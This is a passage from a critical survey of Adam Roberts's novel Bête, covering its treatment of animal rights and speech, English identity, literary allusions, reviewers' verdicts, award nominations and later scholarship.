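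The plot also gives reason to doubt him. Synthetic Vitameat arrives, and according to Ladefoged, most people in this future have become vegetarians. If speciesism were only a liking for bacon, it should have faded as demand for pigs fell. Instead the army burns bêtes on pyres, and soldiers find this less upsetting than killing humans. Fear of an enemy explains some of that, but the soldiers' easier consciences look very much like what Patterson meant.

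The court may not be speciesist in the strict sense, because it protects any talking animal on the same terms, whether cow, cat or rat. It has replaced a line between species with a line based on speech, the ability humans are proudest of. Aalders (2017), in *There is a Riddle Here*, a thesis on uplift fiction, finds this paradox throughout the genre. Uplift stories assume that humans rank above other life, as the word "uplift" implies, and then use talking animals to question that ranking. Aalders thinks *Bête* does this especially well.

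### Cows that talk like citizens

A cow's world must be largely one of smells, grass and other cows, yet the cows in *Bête* talk about leases. Moreno Redondo objects that the chip imposes an unwanted human view of the world on the animals so that they will qualify for rights, instead of extending their own abilities. She contrasts this with Nnedi Okorafor's *Lagoon* (2014), in which aliens off the coast of Nigeria offer sea creatures whatever changes they want. One of these creatures, a swordfish, sets out to break an underwater fuel line because it pollutes her sea. The cow in *Bête* was given no such choice, so on this view the activists may have wronged it before Graham did, by altering its mind to win a legal argument. The cow speaks of its "upgrade" as if it were pleased, but this pleasure may belong to the chip rather than the cow.

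The first cow's speech gives this objection some support. The cow has the chance to tell a human being what it is like to be a cow, but it mentions its life before the chip and then immediately turns to the files it holds about the activists. Priest credits the animals with an animal point of view, but he describes them using it to persuade people and take over farms, as a human political movement would.

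Bauer (2022), in *Reading to Stretch the Imagination*, notes that a humanised pig in a slaughterhouse can make readers feel for it, but also relieves them of responsibility, because they know that no real pig talks like that. She judges such portrayals by a standard taken from the critic Karla Armbruster, who wants a text to make readers identify with the animal as a fellow living being and also to remind them that it differs from them. *Bête* sometimes does both at once. When a cow explaining the lease pauses and rolls its head, Graham can't tell whether it is "searching for the word, or dissuading a fly from settling", which briefly reminds readers that the speaker is a real cow.

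Ladefoged's defence of the novel is more general. She builds it partly on Thomas Nagel's essay about what it is like to be a bat, which treats the distance between minds as a matter of degree. People cannot strictly know what it is like to be another person, and other species are more distant still. She argues that if writers may imagine another person's mind, as women do when they write as men, the greater distance is no reason not to imagine an animal's. But men can read those books and object to how they are portrayed, which real animals cannot do.

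She is more persuasive about readers. Following Suzanne Keen's work on empathy and fiction, she argues that a character needs only a name, a recognisable situation and some hint of feeling to win a reader's sympathy. The character need not be human or even realistic, so a cow with implausible opinions about Morrissey can still make a reader care what happens to cows. She admits that speech doesn't always help, since Cincinnatus's sarcasm mostly makes Graham want to hit him. Keen's list also favours the same animals as the Act does, since Cincinnatus can speak and has a name, while the dumb animals Graham butchers on his rounds are unnamed in the story.

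Ladefoged ends by suggesting that our ignorance of how animals feel should be enough to make us treat them with respect and empathy. Ignorance alone is not enough, because we are equally ignorant of what it is like to be a wineglass. Her conclusion also needs the premise that somebody is probably there to be hurt. Graham comes close to this premise late in the novel, in a passage Ladefoged uses as her epigraph. He speaks of "all animals that have eyes that can look into our eyes", including dumb animals as well as bêtes.

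## How reviewers and scholars read the book

Reviewers in 2014 had less to say about what people owe to animals than about whether *Bête* was any good. Roberts had more or less invited the question by writing "This is the best of me" in his acknowledgements, on the last page. Priest traced the line to John Ruskin's *Sesame and Lilies*, which separates books that pass on news or amusement from "true" books, whose writers have something to say that nobody else can say and want it to last. Priest decided that Roberts was boasting, and rather liked him for it. Hubble concluded that no other writer could have written this book, which would support at least part of the boast, though it is more doubtful that the book is Roberts's best.

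### The best of Roberts?

Andy Sawyer, in Strange Horizons, praises the opening, the stubborn and argumentative narrator, and how the literary jokes deepen into myth. The SF Encyclopedia entry on Roberts ranks the book with *Jack Glass* as his most accomplished novel, and describes it as short but very densely told. Priest found it "almost sluttishly freeform", with hardly any plot, only a string of events and the sort of long, rambling conversation people overhear in a pub. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the sentences are dense even though the plot is loose.

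Priest also finds the society too vague and the animals' revolt "unconvincing and slightly risible". The reviews give some support to the charge of vagueness. Hubble lists the collapse of the car economy among the features of this future, while Priest remembers a motorway full of rushing vehicles, though they may have different chapters in mind. Graham can't report on how cows took over the local economy because he spends much of the crisis living in a tent in a forest, but Roberts chose to put him there. Starburst magazine's reviewer, by contrast, found the way society adapts very believable. Priest still expected *Bête* to be one of the stand-out novels of 2014, and recommended it mainly as a chance to watch a good writer getting better.

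The publicity is more positive. Akademika, a Norwegian bookseller, reprints fourteen press quotes, nearly all of them glowing. One ends "Bete is good stuff" and is credited to Book Zone, but the words come from Deighton's review in *Interzone*. The quote omits his "though", which came straight after a complaint about the love story.

Deighton complains that love drives the plot, yet Graham's feeling for Anne never comes across as a grand passion and is "described, not experienced". Starburst's reviewer says nearly the opposite, that readers share Graham's pain instead of just being told about it, and warns them that they may cry. Sawyer found Graham's conversation with the cat after Anne's death touching and painful, and Niall Alexander, in Reactor, thinks the affair does a lot to humanise Graham. Hubble points to a reason for the coolness in Graham's remark that, because he is English, the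 thought of showing emotion fills him with "an unease bordering on horror". That unease may also be why Graham claims that adults only ever cry for an audience, which Deighton doesn't believe. But knowing why Graham holds back won't necessarily make the love story more moving for a reader like Deighton.

Clegg would have cut most of the book. The opening scene with the cow in the barn held him spellbound, and he thinks it would have made a brilliant short story or novella. He blames his own taste, because he went off disaster novels after reading John Wyndham as a teenager, and most of *Bête* takes place during a disaster. The opening does work perfectly well alone, but a story that ended with the bolt-gun would have no room for the discovery that a bête has been telling it, and that discovery makes the scene better.

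Reviewers also disagree about the jokes. Priest thinks there are too many puns and that the references to pop music and television will date. Clegg enjoyed the pop quotations. Sawyer admits to being smugly proud of those he caught, such as the "ledzep rustle in the hedgerow", from Led Zeppelin's "Stairway to Heaven". He sometimes wondered whether Graham was only a mouthpiece for Roberts' puns, but mostly he thinks the allusions suit a farmer who writes bad poetry. He also thinks they serve the plot. Once the internet has gone, people only half-remember their own culture, so somebody can cite a Klingon proverb with little idea who the Klingons were. Older stories then replace what has been forgotten. Graham, lamed by the deer, becomes the Fisher King, the wounded ruler of Arthurian legend. Cincinnatus coaxes him along with words from "Thomas the Rhymer", a ballad in which the Queen of Elfland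 carries a man away. Sawyer's reading makes the fading of the references part of the story, though it doesn't answer Priest's objection to the number of puns.

### England, manhood and the Sphinx

Hubble calls *Bête* a condition-of-England novel, a label first used for Victorian fiction about what industry was doing to the country. The rationing, artificial meat and urban tent cities belong to a later English tradition, the "cosy catastrophe" of Wyndham and other post-war writers. Those writers often distrusted the welfare state, but by Graham's time people are nostalgic for it. Graham heatedly tells Anne that he remembers when the National Health Service was free. She points out that he is about her age and so too young to remember it, and he then says he remembers people who did.

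Kincaid, in Vector, found the novel so "relentlessly English" that the French name for the animals stood out for making them foreign. His guess that the name also puns on "bet" looks right. Deighton quotes the epigraph, which Roberts attributes to Pete Townshend of the Who, as "You? Better. You? Bête". The song is called "You Better You Bet", so Roberts has replaced "Bet" with "Bête". Sawyer suspects that the foreign name matters to the book's idea of Britishness, which in his view has always needed outsiders who later become part of it. The bêtes fit this well, since they start with a foreign name and end up with the English countryside.

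The novel's treatment of manhood depends on a riddle. In Greek myth, the Sphinx asks what goes on four legs in the morning, two at noon and three in the evening. Oedipus answers that it is a human being, who crawls as a baby, walks upright as an adult and leans on a stick in old age. Roberts calls the three parts of his novel "Two legs in the morning", "Three legs in the afternoon" and "Four legs in the evening". Sawyer quotes the legs in their traditional order but adds that Roberts rearranges them, so his account is consistent with Hubble's. Ladefoged's page numbers for the titles confirm the new order.

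Ladefoged matches the titles to Graham's body. He starts as a man on two legs, needs a walking stick after the deer's attack, and gives way to the vixen. The Sphinx that Graham imagines in Reading Gaol gives a ruder explanation, in which the third leg is a grown man's penis, and he matures only when he becomes the Sphinx and walks on four legs.

Hubble builds an ambitious argument on this speech. Psychoanalysts made Oedipus the model for how a boy becomes a man. The word "man" can mean all humans or only males, so a theory that sets man apart from the animals also tends to leave women out. Roberts' Oedipus is an animal himself and was never separate from nature. Hubble concludes that if the division between man and animal fails, the division into two genders that people built on it fails too.

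The last step of Hubble's argument is persuasive only to readers who already accept much of psychoanalytic theory. Animals also have sexes, so a reader could agree that men are animals without changing any beliefs about men and women. But Hubble could have drawn more support from the plot, because this very male narrator's memories end up in a female fox.

A year before *Bête*, Roberts published *The Riddles of the Hobbit*, a study of Tolkien that, as Hubble explains, treats riddling as an English form and as a model for reading. The opening of *Bête* also has smaller riddles, such as "What's dead that's not dead?", to which the answer is presumably the narrator. Hubble continues to suspect that Roberts is making fun of anyone who takes all this seriously, and the evidence is strong. When Graham borrows E. M. Forster's remark about betraying his country and explains, "It's Forster", Preacherman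 replies that he doesn't care how many stars it has.

A dog barks "Womoh! Sacer!" at Graham, a pun on *homo sacer*, a figure from Roman law whom anybody could kill without committing murder. The philosopher Giorgio Agamben made the figure famous. Every animal in the novel that cannot speak has the same legal position.

### Orwell, Wells and a talking dinner

Nearly every critic mentions George Orwell's *Animal Farm* (1945), in which farm animals drive out their farmer and the pigs who take charge become as bad as he was. The comparison explains the farms where bêtes are in charge and humans do the work, as well as some of the novel's wording. Sawyer thinks Roberts' most ingenious trick is to combine the Sphinx's riddle with Orwell's slogan "Four legs good, two legs bad". Hubble notices that the Sphinx also borrows Orwell's ending, telling Graham that he will look from pig to man and be unable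 to tell the difference. The Sphinx presents this as growing up, whereas in Orwell it is the final betrayal of the revolution. The comparison helps less with the animals themselves, because Orwell's pigs stand for Soviet politicians, while readers of *Bête* have to ask what a real pig would want.

The publisher advertised the novel as an *Island of Doctor Moreau* for the twenty-first century. In H. G. Wells' 1896 novel, a surgeon on a remote island carves animals into roughly human shape and teaches them to speak. Deighton finds the comparison a stretch, since nobody in *Bête* performs vivisection. He is right that the methods differ, and the pain of Moreau's surgery is much of the horror in Wells' book. But Moreau, like the activists in *Bête*, remakes animals in the human image without asking them. The endings are even more alike, with Wells' narrator returning to England and unable to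 stop seeing the people around him as beasts.

Kincaid (2014), in *Paul Kincaid's From the Other Side, September 2014*, preferred a funnier comparison, the restaurant scene in Douglas Adams' *Hitchhiker's Guide* series. A large, cow-like animal, bred to want to be eaten and to be able to say so, comes to the table and recommends parts of its own body. Arthur Dent is appalled, and another diner asks whether he would rather eat an animal that didn't want to be eaten. Roberts reverses the scene by having a cow say no to a man who shoots it anyway. This is the best of the three comparisons for the barn scene, because in both cases somebody has to decide whether the animal's words make any difference, but it is of little use once the war begins.

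Hubble also compares the novel to *Gulliver's Travels*. Ladefoged explains that the comparison fits because Jonathan Swift's rational horses are more honest than people, as the bêtes claim to be. But Ladefoged thinks the bêtes lose some of this superiority when they copy human ways of making war.

### Animals before machines

Most of the first reviewers treated the chip mainly as a way to get animals talking. Priest gives it a sentence or two before moving on to the prose and the plot. Hubble explains it briefly, then returns to the subject of England. Deighton reports that a character shouts "Butlerian Jihad!", the name of the holy war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune*, but lists it only as a nod to earlier science fiction. None of the fourteen press quotes that Akademika reprints mentions artificial intelligence, although the publisher's description beside them does. Short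 quotes are weak evidence, though, and the reviewers also had the novel's grieving, swearing butcher to write about.

There are exceptions. Sawyer treats whether the bêtes are self-aware or only clever algorithms as the novel's central question, and says that Roberts never quite resolves it. Clegg recommends the book to anyone who likes the philosophy of AI. The SF Encyclopedia entry mentions the references to speculation about whether AIs might become conscious. thrak goes furthest, arguing that Graham's lack of sentiment about animals lets him notice from the start that the bêtes don't sound like animals. thrak adds that other people might miss this because the English love animals partly as symbols, and would rather hear what they hope an animal thinks than what it actually thinks.

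### One nomination

Deighton predicted that the book would get Roberts his usual award nomination, and the novel itself received just one. Locus' *2015 Campbell and Sturgeon Awards Finalists* (2015) includes *Bête* among sixteen finalists for the John W. Campbell Memorial Award, which a jury gives to the best science fiction novel of the year. The Science Fiction Awards Database's *John W. Campbell Memorial Award 2015* lists Claire North's *The First Fifteen Lives of Harry August* as the winner. The organisers said that the list was longer than usual, partly because of a controversy over awards without juries and partly because 2014 had been such a good year. The length of the list makes a place on it less of a distinction, but the other finalists included William Gibson, Cixin Liu and Emily St. John Mandel.

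*Locus* also put *Bête* on its recommended reading list, as City of Tongues' *‘The Changeling’ Included in 2014 Locus Recommended Reading List* (2015) noted, and the novel came 24th in the magazine's 2015 readers' poll. The Science Fiction Awards Database records no nomination for it from the Arthur C. Clarke Award, which had shortlisted three of Roberts' earlier novels, or for the British Science Fiction Association's novel award, which *Jack Glass* had won. The Association's members did nominate the cover, according to the Science Fiction Awards Database's *Blacksheep*. The novelist Nina Allan, a fellow finalist for the Campbell, was pleased to see *Bête* on that shortlist because she thought it a special book that earlier shortlists had missed.

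### The scholars arrive

Academic interest started slowly. Aalders discussed the novel in a 2017 thesis on uplift, and Charlotte Rogers wrote about its language and ethics in Wales Arts Review in 2019. Rogers, whom Ladefoged quotes, sees Graham becoming "softer and more human" and wonders whether the theme is tolerance. That reading seems mild for a story in which the two sides end up living apart. Ladefoged wrote in 2020 that Graham becomes less human and more humane. Moreno Redondo's study of animals in recent science fiction appeared the same year.

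Liza Bauer has written much of the work since then, which partly explains the growth in publications. Her 2021 article takes its title from the last part of the novel, which reviewers had mostly avoided discussing so as not to give away the ending. She argues that the "postanimal" narrator of *Bête* doesn't fit "nonhuman narration", literary theorists' existing category for stories told by animals or things. She also questions how far the book leaves a human point of view behind, since telling a story tends to make the teller sound human.

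Bauer's 2024 book, *Livestock and Literature*, has a chapter on *Bête* after one on Margaret Atwood's MaddAddam trilogy. Bauer looks for fiction that resists treating farm animals as commodities, and groups her examples by whether the animals fight back, are changed by biotechnology or live closely with people. *Bête* could go in all three groups. In the same year, she and Nora Castle published their chapter on uplift and the "killable". Boothby, reviewing the collection that includes their chapter, called *Bête* a key text in the field.

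*Nonhuman Entanglements in Adam Roberts's Science Fiction* (2024) applies Roberts' criticism to his fiction. In his academic book *Science Fiction*, Roberts describes the genre as an encounter with difference, usually one new thing that separates the imagined world from ours. The chapter places Roberts among writers who find that difference in animals and plants, rather than in outer space where readers tend to look for it, at a time when climate change and pandemics are disrupting food supplies. It pairs *Bête* with his earlier novel *By Light Alone*, in which people can live on sunlight absorbed through their hair and the rich shave their heads to show that they can afford to eat.
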